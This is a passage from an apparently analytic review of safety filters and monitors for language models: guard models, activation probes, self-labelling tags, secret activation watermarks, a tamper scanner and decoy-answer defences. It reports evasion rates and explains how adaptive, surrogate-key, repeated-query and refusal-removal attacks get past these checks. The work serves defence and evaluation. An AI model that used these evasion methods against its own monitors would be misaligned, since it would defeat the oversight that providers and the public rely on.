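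Detection could also fall below 48%. When Lee and colleagues added examples of successful evasion to LADE's reference set, its detection rate on new prompts from one automated attack rose from 42% to 93.5%, and its false-positive rate rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. They then optimised the adaptive attack against the expanded filter, whose detection rate fell from 96% to 48%. The original LADE caught only 24% under this stronger attack. They acknowledge that anyone who knows LADE's fixed set of tokens can optimise against it, so LADE has no key in Kerckhoffs's sense.

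These figures suggest that LADE is harder to evade than the guard models, but they don't show why. The adaptive test measured only whether each filter caught a prompt, not whether the prompts it missed produced useful harmful answers. If many of those answers were useless, Lee and colleagues' explanation would be right and LADE would be better than its 48% suggests.

Another of their tests did count harmful answers, with mixed results. An automated attack that took no account of LADE got harmful answers from Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct with 44 of 50 prompts, and LADE reduced this to none. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B, the attack succeeded 42 times without a defence and 41 times with LADE. The attack had moved Gemma's first-token probabilities away from those of known harmful requests, yet the model still answered. An attacker can therefore sometimes evade a filter that reads its signal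 from the guarded model without spoiling the answer. LADE looks only at the first token, and a filter that kept reading the signal throughout the response might make it harder to both avoid detection and get a harmful answer.

### Why complete evasion leads back to the baseline

Even if all four premises hold, and the attacker finds an attack that the filter never flags, the attacker has only got back to where they would have been without a filter. If $h(a)$ and $\varepsilon(a)$ are the values of $h$ and $\varepsilon$ for attack $a$, a filter that leaves the model unchanged satisfies

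$$\max_a h(a)\,\varepsilon(a)\le\max_a h(a).$$

The left side is the attacker's best success rate with the filter, and the right side is the best rate without it. The two are equal only if some attack that is best at drawing out harm also evades the filter every time. Even then, the attacker may have spent time and computing power finding that attack.

This reply rests on three assumptions: the filter reveals nothing that leads the attacker to better attacks or harmful knowledge, it doesn't make the model more compliant, and the provider would release the same model to the same people without the filter. A filter can be worse than no filter only if at least one of these assumptions is false.

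A leak counts as new only if it concerns the guarded material or makes that material easier to extract. A filter could leak something new by confirming that a blocked answer was accurate, for instance. Learning how to evade the filter doesn't count, because without the filter there would be nothing to evade.

A defence can also leave a model less safe than it would be with none. SafeDecoding is meant to make answers safer by changing the probabilities with which a model picks its tokens. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Llama-2-13B-Chat complied with 4 of 1,133 harmful requests without a defence and 177 with SafeDecoding. On the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat, SafeDecoding reduced compliance from 112 requests to 8, so the effect depends on the model. Lee and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it well for the larger model.

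A small increase in harmful answers is weaker evidence that a filter helps attackers. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful answers rose from 5 of 50 without a defence to 11 with LADE. LADE can only withhold answers, so the increase must come from differences between test runs.

Training a mark into a model also lowered its scores on ordinary benchmarks by up to 2.2 percentage points in Aremu and colleagues' tests. That makes the model slightly less useful, but it doesn't by itself help an attacker.

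False confidence in a filter causes harm by leading the provider to take risks it would otherwise avoid. Llama Guard 3 caught every prompt in Lee and colleagues' ordinary attack but only 2% of those in the adaptive one. A developer who saw only the first result might release a more capable model or drop another safeguard. Suppose a provider would offer an unfiltered model to 1,000 vetted customers but opens the filtered version to a million people. Total harm could rise even if the filter lowered each attacker's chance of success, because far more attackers would have access.

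### Many tries

A low failure rate can be misleading because attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a blocking filter fails once in 200 tries, $p$ is 0.005. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.995^{1000}$, or 99.3%. The chance of at least one success passes 50% on the 139th try. To keep the attacker's chance over 1,000 tries to 5%, the filter could fail no more than about once in 19,500 tries.

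Closing accounts makes it harder to get those tries. If the provider closes each account after ten blocks, the attacker has a 4.9% chance of succeeding before losing an account, and 1,000 tries could require 100 accounts.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either side. Suppose a filter misses every version of one request in 200 and catches every version of the others. Its average failure rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request 1,000 times has a 0.5% chance of success, rather than the 99.3% chance they would have if the attempts were independent. But an attacker who learns from each block may do better than the formula predicts.

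With silent flagging, the attacker receives every response but has to escape notice every time, so repetition works against them. An automated attack evaded Aremu and colleagues' mark 68% of the time, which would be a very poor result for a filter that blocks. But the probability that ten harmful responses all go unflagged is $0.68^{10}$, or 2.1%. On average, about two go unflagged before the first flag.

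Harmless users make many requests too. At a 1% false-positive rate, someone who has ten harmless exchanges has a 9.6% chance of at least one flag. The provider could wait for a second flag before reviewing the account:

| Flags needed for review | Attacker reviewed after ten harmful responses | Harmless user reviewed after ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 0.4% |

Waiting for the second flag misses ten more attackers in every 100 but cuts wrongful reviews by a factor of more than 20. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because a toxicologist who triggers the filter once is likely to ask similar questions again.

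### What the impossibility proofs establish

Several mathematical results seem to show that filters cannot work. They do establish limits, but none proves that evading a deployed filter is cheap.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start with models that write programs. By Rice's theorem, a standard result in computing theory, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly judge every program by what it would do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as they concede, it doesn't technically apply to real computers.

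Their second result covers outputs of limited length. Harmful text remains harmful when encoded if the recipient can decode it. If a model can apply any reversible encoding, and the filter has no information about which encodings the user can undo, any output could be a disguised version of something forbidden. A filter that must never let forbidden content through would therefore have to block every output.

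Real filters don't have to meet such a strict standard, since providers accept some missed harm and some false alarms. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models may make mistakes when they transform text, although adding tools could fix this. The proof also concerns a filter that judges the output without knowing about the encoding, whereas an exchange classifier also reads the user's instructions, though it might not understand them.

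Glukhov and colleagues add that a knowledgeable user could combine several permitted answers into something harmful, which a filter that judges each response separately can't rule out. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) rely on the fact that a filter usually has less computing power than the model it guards. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. They construct a model that has time to open a puzzle hidden in a prompt and follow the harmful instructions inside. If such puzzles are secure, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

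Evasion takes little effort in this construction because the harmful prompts are easy to make. The theorem shows that some model behaves this way, but not that any deployed model does. Ball and colleagues admit that their construction may be contrived, but defend it by pointing out that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial later led to damaging attacks.

Another of their theorems covers output filters, including ones with more computing power than the model. It shows that a model can produce outputs that are harmful by some standard but that no efficient filter can distinguish from a safe model's outputs. The proof constructs that standard of harm, so the result doesn't mean that people can disguise ordinary harmful instructions this well and still use them. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters with no access to the model's internals, though an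 activation probe does have some access.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. The proof uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". This must be true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them but only finitely many algorithms of at most $n$ bits.

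Suppose a checker could verify the statement for one of them. A short algorithm could search through all forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it found that prompt, and output it. Writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so for a large enough $n$ this algorithm would be shorter than $n$ bits. That contradicts the statement, so the checker can't verify it. Vassilev also gives a version for systems that accept prompts of limited length.

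Vassilev infers from this that some forbidden prompts will evade any policy. But the fact the checker can't verify is about the length of algorithms, not about whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that blocks every prompt couldn't verify that fact either, yet no prompt would get past it. The proof therefore isn't enough to show that unprovable truths lead to successful attacks.

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on that step. His proof doesn't show attackers how to find an evading prompt, and a prompt that worked against old rules may fail against updated ones. In NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, he recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, update their safeguards and prepare to recover quickly when an attack gets through. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than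 attackers have.

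## Marks added to harmful responses, open and secret

The filters described so far look for signs of harm that a model produces anyway. A provider can also train the model to mark its harmful responses. Anyone can read an open mark, such as the word "harmful" at the end of an answer, but reading a secret mark requires a key. Open marks came first, and their weaknesses help explain why researchers began to add keys.

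### Models that label their own answers

*Self-Guard* (Wang et al., 2023) trained a model to end every answer with a tag, either "harmful" or "harmless". The model first learned to explain why a text was harmful or harmless, then learned to add the tag from example answers that ended in the right one. A filter of fewer than ten lines of code deletes a "harmless" tag and passes the answer on, and replaces any answer tagged "harmful" with a stock reply. The provider needs no second model, but it can't show any of the answer until the model has written the tag.

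In tests on Vicuna, an open chatbot with little safety training, harmful answers got through 61.1% of the time without the tag and 5.2% with it. These rates are averages over plain harmful requests and nine known jailbreaks. Most of the remaining failures were harmless answers to harmful questions, which the model had tagged correctly.

A second set of prompts covered 13 uses that OpenAI's policies forbade at the time, and here the results were mixed. The table gives the share of prompts that got a forbidden answer:

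| Forbidden use | Vicuna alone | Vicuna with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 44% | 6% |
| Fraud | 55% | 3% |
| Legal advice | 56% | 78% |
| Financial advice | 52% | 87% |
| Health advice | 62% | 87% |

The tag stopped nearly all the answers about malware and fraud, but users got more legal, financial and health advice than they did from Vicuna alone. This is probably because Wang and colleagues train the model to answer every question in detail and rely on the tag for all blocking. Financial advice isn't harmful in the ordinary sense, so the model tags it "harmless" and the filter lets it through. For these categories $h$ is higher than $h_0$, and the filter catches very little. The safeguard made forbidden answers on these topics easier to get than they were without it, though this was caused by the training and not by the tag being readable.

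Adding examples from all 13 categories to the training data cut the average success rate from 38.2% to 8.6%. The underlying model presumably still writes the answers, so anyone who obtained it without the filter would have a more compliant model than the original Vicuna.

*A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training the model to produce a new token, a red flag, at some point in any harmful answer. The training also penalises changes to harmless answers and to the text after the flag, to keep the model's behaviour otherwise the same. None of this makes a harmful answer more likely, so the model should still refuse whatever it refused before. The provider can check the flag's probability at every token and treat the answer as harmful once that passes 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model,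 without waiting for the flag to appear.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, added a marker much earlier, during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from web text. They scored the text for harm and scattered the marker through each unsafe passage, at positions amounting to 5% of its length. When the finished model writes, Safe Beam Search keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. It discards the half in which the marker is most likely and continues with the most probable of the rest. The marker is therefore used to steer the model away from harmful text, rather than to trigger a filter that blocks it.

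Labelling seems to last better when it starts in pretraining. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on school maths problems, because even harmless training of this kind tends to weaken refusals. Afterwards, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on the model where the marker had been introduced in pretraining, and about 30% of the time on one where it had been introduced only in fine-tuning. Part of the gap may come from other changes to the pretraining data, such as rewriting harmful pages as lessons. Those changes alone had reduced the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. The models were also small, with 1.7 billion parameters.

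### Who can read the label

Self-Guard and the red flag are both designed for a provider that removes the label before the user sees the answer. Xhonneux and colleagues specify that users reach the model only through a website or an API, and that the provider checks every answer first. If the label stayed in the text, users would learn whether each answer had been marked harmful, much as they do from a filter that blocks visibly. If they could also see the label's probability, they could use it as a graded score to refine their attacks, an advantage that otherwise comes from having a copy of the filter.

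A user who has the model's weights can read the label and ignore it. Xhonneux and colleagues say their method doesn't apply in this case, because a harmful answer is just as usable with a flag in it. Maini and colleagues released their model openly, so anyone who downloads it can switch off Safe Beam Search and read the marker's probability for their own purposes. The only remaining protection is the effect of pretraining on the model itself. Maini and colleagues tested whether this effect survives harmless fine-tuning, which is an easier test than fine-tuning meant to remove it.

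An attacker who knows that the tag is the word "harmless" can try to make the model write it, so Wang and colleagues replaced their two tags with code words that only the developer knows. The success rate of attacks was between 4.7% and 5.8% whichever codes they used, compared with 5.2% for the plain words, so a model can learn a secret label as easily as an open one. But the attacks in this test took no account of the codes, so the result is weak evidence of how well the codes would resist someone trying to defeat them. The codes also pass through the text of every answer, so a single filtering mistake could expose them.

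A provider can also spread a secret mark through the text as a statistical pattern, but keeping the key secret may not stop outsiders from recognizing the mark. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) tested an observer who had no key or detector, only up to 4,000 labelled outputs from each of 16 key holders. For one well-known method, the observer identified the key holder behind a new text 73.0% of the time, compared with 6.25% by guessing. The model's activations are a better place for a secret mark because users never see them and so can't collect examples.

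The idea of planting a recognisable pattern in a neural network's activations is older than chatbots. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), the developers built deliberate weak spots, called trapdoors, into neural networks. An attacker searching for a way to fool the network would tend to find a trapdoor, and the network's activations would then resemble a signature the developers recorded in advance. A trapdoor marks the attack, but for language models it would be more useful to mark the harmful answer, whatever attack produced it.

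### A secret direction in the activations

Aremu and colleagues do this with activation watermarking, a method they published in March 2026 and later revised. They start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. At each layer, a token's activations are a list of 3,584 numbers, $a_t$. The key, $w$, is another list of 3,584 numbers, which the provider draws at random. Both lists are directions in a 3,584-dimensional space, and the researchers want the model's activations to point along $w$ only when it is writing something harmful.

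The cosine of the angle between the two measures how well they line up:

$$c_t=\frac{a_t\cdot w}{\lVert a_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

An ordinary probe looks for a direction that already separates harmful from harmless text. Here the provider picks the direction first and then changes the model to fit it, using this loss for each training example:

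$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{t\in J}\big[\mathrm{KL}_t-\lambda\,r_t\,c_t\big] & \text{if the answer is harmful,}\\[2ex]\displaystyle\sum_{t\in J}\big[\mathrm{KL}_t+\lambda\,r_t\,c_t\big] & \text{if it is harmless.}\end{cases}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the mark. $J$ contains the tokens from where the harm begins to the end of the answer, or all of the answer's tokens if it is harmless. The weight $r_t$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 over those tokens.

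Suppose $\lambda$ is 5, and a token with weight 0.8 has a cosine of 0.1. In a harmful answer, the mark's term reduces the loss by $5\times0.8\times0.1=0.4$. If training turns the activations towards $w$ until the cosine is 0.3, the reduction grows to 1.2. In a harmless answer, the same turn would increase the amount added to the loss from 0.4 to 1.2. Minimising the loss therefore moves harmful activations towards $w$ and harmless ones away from it. The KL term penalises changes to the model's output, so training favours changes that affect the activations but hardly affect the text.

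The weight rises because many harmful answers open with sentences that could also begin a harmless one, and marking those sentences would cause false alarms. Aremu and colleagues use another guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, to find the first unsafe token. They tried 72 combinations of settings and got the best results with $\lambda=5$, a low learning rate and a mark in layer 23, towards the end of the network.

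The paper describes the training as making harmless activations orthogonal to $w$. But the loss as written keeps falling as the cosine between a harmless token's activation and $w$ drops below 0, so it also pushes these activations to point away from $w$. Only the KL term limits this. The extra push widens the gap between harmful and harmless answers, but it also disturbs harmless answers more than orthogonality requires.

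To score a finished answer, the provider averages the cosines over its tokens, with weights $v_t$, and flags the answer if the result exceeds a threshold:

$$T=\frac{\sum_t v_t\,c_t}{\sum_t v_t}>\tau.$$

As with the other monitors, $\tau$ allows a 1% false-positive rate. Computing $T$ takes one cosine per token, which is negligible compared with running the model.

Averaging can dilute a short harmful passage, as with Google's probes. Aremu and colleagues saw misses when the harmful content was sparse or indirect. They generally capped answers at 256 tokens, and a commercial model's much longer answers could dilute a harmful passage more.

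A leaked key can be replaced, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but only by training the model again. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model took about four hours on one graphics processor (GPU). For a large commercial model, the computation would cost far more, and the provider would have to repeat its tests on the new version.

### Why a guessed direction misses

An attacker could pick a direction at random and hope that it lies close to $w$. In a space with many dimensions this almost never works. Let $u$ be the guess, and choose coordinates so that $u$ is the first axis. The cosine between $u$ and $w$ is then the first coordinate of $w$ divided by its length. The squares of the cosines between $w$ and all $d$ axes add up to 1. Since $w$ is random and favours no axis, each square has the same expected value, so

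$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(u,w)\big]=\frac1d,\qquad\text{typical size of the cosine}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{3584}}\approx0.017.$$

A cosine of 0.017 corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. The typical cosine would be 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.1 in 100 dimensions. In 3,584 dimensions, a random guess has about a two in a billion chance of having a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

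The same calculation applies to an attacker who downloads Qwen, draws a key $w'$ and trains a marked copy. They can search for prompts that elicit a harmful answer while keeping the activations away from $w'$. But $w'$ is nearly at right angles to $w$, so moving the activations away from $w'$ barely changes their alignment with $w$. An attacker who retrains an ordinary probe, by contrast, gets much the same direction every time.

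This protects only against evasion that is specific to one key. Every marked copy learns from the same labels when to turn its activations towards its own direction. If a harmful answer is so unusual that the model doesn't treat it as harmful, the activations won't turn towards $w'$ or $w$, and the answer will evade both detectors. Choosing the directions at random can't prevent this, and experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

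### Results against ordinary attacks

Aremu and colleagues first tested the mark against four families of attacks that took no account of any monitor. Three families use ready-made templates, which cost an attacker almost nothing. The fourth searches automatically for a prompt that works. The table gives evasion rates at a 1% false-positive rate, with harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled exchanges, for comparison:

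| Source of the harmful answers | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Activation probe | Secret mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, no attack | 33% | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| Templates, first family | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| Templates, second family | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Templates, third family | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| Automated search | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |

The mark missed the fewest answers in three of the four families, and the probe did better in the first. Without an attack, the mark missed a third of the harmful answers and Qwen3Guard missed only a fifth, even though the mark's training examples also came from BeaverTails. So the mark has an advantage only under attack, and even then it misses between a third and two-thirds of the answers.

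Some of the differences are small in absolute terms. The unrounded rates for the third family are consistent with a test of 41 harmful answers, of which Qwen3Guard missed 16 and the mark missed 14. The rates for the automated search are consistent with 168 answers, of which Qwen3Guard missed 147 and the mark missed 114, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The probe's rates don't fit any of these totals, so it was probably tested on a different set of answers, and comparisons with it are less reliable.

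### Attackers with a key of their own

In the harder test, the attacker prepares the attack on a surrogate. For the mark, the surrogate is a copy trained with a different key. The attacks took about 14 hours to optimise on one GPU and evaded detection with the provider's key 37% of the time, compared with at least 79% for the monitors without keys.

Such prompts were rare in a test with four keys. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 passed the attacker's own checks, and 6 of those 16 also went unflagged under a key the attacker didn't hold. That is 38%, but with only 16 prompts the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 61%. Under silent flagging, the attacker can't tell which six are safe to use, and two prompts picked at random from the 16 have only a 12.5% chance of both going unflagged.

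In a similar comparison in the March version of the paper, attacks worked less often against other keys than against the key used to develop them. Aremu and colleagues attribute the attacks that did carry over to answers that produce a weak signal under every key, which is the weakness that random directions can't fix. Their discussion says that attacks optimised against one key "do not transfer" to others, but their results support only the claim that most don't.

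The researchers also tried attacks developed on another company's model, Mistral-7B, unchanged on the marked Qwen. The reported evasion rates were 0.5% for the automated search and 0.2% for the second template family. These rates probably count every prompt, including the many that drew no harmful answer, so they shouldn't be compared with the 37%. They can't be shares of harmful answers alone, because a detector that catches 99.5% of those at a 1% false-positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.985, and the paper reports 0.93.

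### How much the key gains

The main claim for the mark rests on the surrogate results, where the evasion rate was 37%, compared with 79% for the best rival. But the automated attack that ignored all monitors evaded the mark 68% of the time. By these figures, an attacker does better by ignoring the mark than by spending 14 hours optimising against the wrong key.

Optimising against the wrong key probably doesn't backfire. The two tests use prompts chosen in different ways. For the ordinary attacks, Aremu and colleagues kept every prompt that drew a harmful answer from the unmarked model, whether or not any monitor would catch it. In the surrogate test, the attacker keeps only prompts that draw a harmful answer and also evade the surrogate. Each monitor has its own surrogate, so each is tested on a different set of prompts. The 68% and the 37% were therefore measured on different sets of answers,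 and the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of adapting to the mark.

An attacker is free to use whichever method works best, so a provider should compare the monitors by their worst results:

| Monitor | Worst ordinary attack | Surrogate attack | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Activation probe | 86% | 93% | 93% |
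| Secret mark | 68% | 37% | 68% |

The mark still does better than Qwen3Guard, but it reduces evasion by less than a quarter, from 88% to 68%. Allowing for sampling error, the reduction is between 11 and 28 percentage points. For the provider, the mark catches more than twice as many such answers, 32 in every 100 compared with about 12 for Qwen3Guard.

The 68% figure may be too favourable. In an analysis of thresholds in the March version, the mark catches only 21% of harmful answers from the second template family, compared with 33% in the main results. If the lower figure is right, the mark's worst evasion rate is 79% and its lead over Qwen3Guard shrinks to about nine percentage points.

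The secret key seems to protect the mark against attackers who rely on a surrogate. A surrogate made the ordinary probe easier to evade but had no similar effect on the mark. However, the key can't make the detector recognise harm that it would have missed anyway, and most of the mark's failures come from such misses.

### Telling twenty secrets apart

A provider may want to know which rule an answer broke. Aremu and colleagues tested this with 20 invented people, each with a biography and a secret string that looked like a password. They trained one model to know all 20 secrets and gave each person a separate random direction. In 3,584 dimensions, even the closest of the 190 pairs of directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.05, so the marks hardly interfere with one another.

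The provider computes the average cosine with each direction and flags the answer if the largest average exceeds the threshold. The direction with the largest average also identifies the person, and this identification was correct about 80% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. Some of the test prompts were written to disguise their purpose.

Aremu and colleagues treat each person as a stand-in for a separate policy, such as one on malware or weapons. Real policies would be harder to separate. A password is a fixed string that the model has memorised, so an answer either contains it or doesn't, but a single answer can involve both malware and fraud.

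They also report that the detectors caught about 80% of disclosures at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate used in the other tests. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of harmless prompts, but the dataset they describe for this experiment has only 5,000 examples in all. The false-positive rate is therefore uncertain, though the catch rate may well be right.

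### Costs to the model and untested attackers

In the revised paper, the largest benchmark loss is 2.2 percentage points. In the March version, the score on school maths problems fell 7.1 points, from 84.2% to 77.1%. Aremu and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance can upset a calculation with many steps. The unmarked model's scores also changed between versions, from 60% to 77% on a test of following instructions, so the smaller loss may partly reflect a different way of testing. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen lost half a point on that test.

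The threat model leaves out two kinds of attacker. The first has the weights of the marked model and could study its activations directly, but would have little reason to, since no detector runs on their machine. The second can query the detector, and this omission matters more. Aremu and colleagues allow unlimited queries to the model but assume that the attacker never learns a verdict. A provider that acts on its flags reveals some verdicts, because an attacker whose account is closed knows that something in it triggered the detector. Nobody has measured how many such hints an attacker would need to find prompts that evade the real key.

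According to the introduction of the March version, attackers without the key can't reliably evade detection, however much computing power they have. The geometry supports this claim for attackers who try to guess the key, but it doesn't rule out finding answers that evade detection under every key. The paper lists among its limitations that there is no proof that a stronger attack is impossible.

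Qwen3Guard-Stream labelled where the harm began in each training example, so the training partly teaches Qwen to reproduce a guard model's judgement, including any kinds of harm it misses. In the tests, a GPT model from OpenAI classified the answers as harmful or safe. Any harmful answer it misclassified as safe was left out of the evasion rate, even if the answer carried no mark.

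## Whether attackers can locate the filter or what it guards

An attacker can evade a filter without knowing where its signal comes from, as happened in the automated attacks on the secret mark. Finding the source could be more useful. An attacker who located a safeguard inside a model could remove it. They might also use a harm detector to find the material it guards, and learn things they would never have learned from the model alone. Whether they could remove the safeguard depends mostly on who holds the model's weights, and what they could learn from the detector depends mostly on what information it contains.

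### Hosted and downloadable models

Customers of a hosted model see only its behaviour, which may show what topics the provider blocks but not how a probe recognises them. Two quite different probes can give the same verdicts on every exchange a customer has tried, so the customer can't identify the direction a probe measures from verdicts alone. Even a customer who worked it out couldn't delete the probe from the provider's servers.

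Anyone who downloads a model can inspect every weight and record the activations for any text. They can then find and weaken the structure that safety training leaves in the model, as many people have done. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a count of 8,608 modified models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The modified models complied with 74–80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

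An attacker could weaken a model's refusals whether or not the provider had added a detector. The structure behind those refusals comes from training the model to refuse, and weakening it roughly restores the model that would have existed without that training. An external probe adds nothing to the weights for an attacker to find.

Training writes the mark into the model's weights. If a provider published a marked model and also hosted it behind a detector, people could study the published copy for traces of the secret direction and use what they found against the hosted service. Aremu and colleagues didn't test this. The obvious precaution is never to publish weights that carry a key still in use.

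### Checking a model for tampering

Defenders can look for the same structure. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner for organisations that download a model and want to know whether someone has altered its safety training. The scanner reads the model's activations and doesn't need it to answer any harmful request.

The scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair share most of their wording, but one is harmful and the other harmless. The scanner records the activations at the last token of each prompt and averages them for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the scanner measures how far apart the groups lie along it:

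$$S=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average position along the direction and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a group. If the harmful prompts average 6, the harmless ones average 1, and the spread is 1.25, then the separation $S$ is 4. In a model without safety training the groups tend to overlap, which makes $S$ small.

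The scanner repeats this for two related distinctions, such as the one between ordinary instructions and attempts to override a model's instructions. Its first check passes a model if the smallest of the three separations is above 3.5, gives a warning between 2 and 3.5, and rates anything lower as critical. The second check, which needs measurements from a verified copy of the original model, requires that the cosine between the old and new directions be above 0.8 and that the separation change by less than 20%. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

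Messenger tried the scanner on 14 models and also gave each model 20 harmful requests. He sorted the models that lacked intact safety training into four classes:

| Safety training | Example | Separation | Direction compared with the original | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or removed | Llama 3.1 8B before instruction training | 0.69 | Absent or variable | 75% |
| Separation reduced, direction rotated | A modified Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | Cosine as low as 0.30 | 93% |
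| Direction rotated only | A modified Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | Cosine 0.84 on average | 100% |
| Both intact, behaviour retrained | Another modified Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | Preserved | 97% |

The first check caught the first two classes and missed the last two. The method's limits are clearest in the retrained Llama, whose separation was close to the original's 5.67 and never fell below 4.01 at any layer Messenger tried. The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but it answered both. Messenger concludes that activations from the middle of the network can't reveal this kind of change.

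He counts the modified Gemma as a success for the second check, but his figures don't support that. At the layer the scanner selected, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%. Both are within the scanner's limits, so the model should have passed. The cosine fell to 0.70 at some layers, so a rule based on the worst layer would have flagged the model, but it might also reject models fine-tuned for innocent purposes.

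Messenger also classified each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13. This gave the right label for 10 models, or 71%, but with so few models the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. In two of the four errors, the model's label may be wrong rather than the scanner's result. One of these was a Mistral model, published as an ordinary instruction-tuned release, that scored 1.39 and answered 95% of the harmful requests. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 units wide, about as large as the passing score. Messenger recommends using the scanner as a quick first screen, followed by behavioural tests.

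Because Messenger published the scanner, people who modify models can check whether their version passes before they share it. He accepts this risk because they can already measure how often a model complies, and because two existing models pass the first check. A modified model that passes is no more harmful than it would be without the scanner, unless a company trusts the result and skips its other tests.

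### Leaving wrong answers for the attacker

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that attackers will remove a published model's refusals, and reports that modified versions of nearly every popular model appear within days of its release. He changes what the attacker gets after the removal instead of trying to prevent it.

Defenders in computer security have long used such deception. They set up decoy machines, known as honeypots, or leave false documents for intruders to steal. Russinovich puts the decoy into the model's weights, where an attacker can't simply discard it. The published model refuses harmful requests as usual. If someone removes the refusals, the model gives fluent answers that often contain an error in a critical detail.

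The first stage trains the model in two states at once. When its refusals are removed in simulation, the model learns to give false answers to hazardous questions. In its normal state, it learns to keep refusing those questions and to answer ordinary ones as before. The second stage samples answers from the simulated state, has another model judge them, and trains the original model to prefer fatally flawed answers to usable ones.

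Russinovich checked with a harmless marker phrase that training can tie a behaviour to the modified state. He trained Qwen3-14B to begin its answers with the phrase, and measured how probable that opening was before and after an actual removal of the refusals:

| How the model learned the phrase | Published state | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| During simulated removal | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| In its normal state | 78.31% | 0.14% |

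The main tests covered eight models and used requests about chemical and biological hazards. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer had a fatal flaw, meaning an error that makes the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. Seven models met the criteria that Russinovich had set in advance. After the removal of refusals, 51–90% of their answers had fatal flaws, an increase of 27 to 84 percentage points over the same models without the defence. These are some of the results:

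| Model | Fatally flawed, no defence | Fatally flawed, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (failed the criteria) | 14% | 20% |

An attacker may still get a correct answer but will see no sign that it is correct, and acting on a wrong answer wastes time and materials.

These figures depend on the judge. A human expert, who didn't know its verdicts, confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws it had found. The expert also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers it had passed. If $f$ is the judge's rate and the same errors apply to all answers, the corrected rate is

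$$f'=0.857f+0.404(1-f).$$

For Qwen3-14B, this correction lowers the defended rate from 90% to 81% and raises the undefended rate from 19% to 49%, so the gain falls from 71 percentage points to 32. Russinovich likewise estimates that the correction halves the gains. The defence still has a considerable effect, but much of the original gap arose because the judge missed errors that undefended models make.

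### What the attacker can recover

An attacker can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. With 64 answers per question, Russinovich could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 18 of 24 requests on the undefended Qwen3-14B and for 2 of 24 on the defended one. On the defended Qwen3.5-27B the figure was 15 of 24, so the defence on that model does little against an attacker who asks repeatedly.

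Outside information also weakens the defence. An attacker who could check every critical detail recovered 42% of procedures from the defended Qwen3-14B. When the attacker brought in information from another model, the share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. If an undefended copy of the model is public, attackers can use that instead. The defence has no effect on jailbreaks that work through the prompt, because these leave the weights unchanged and so never trigger the false answers.

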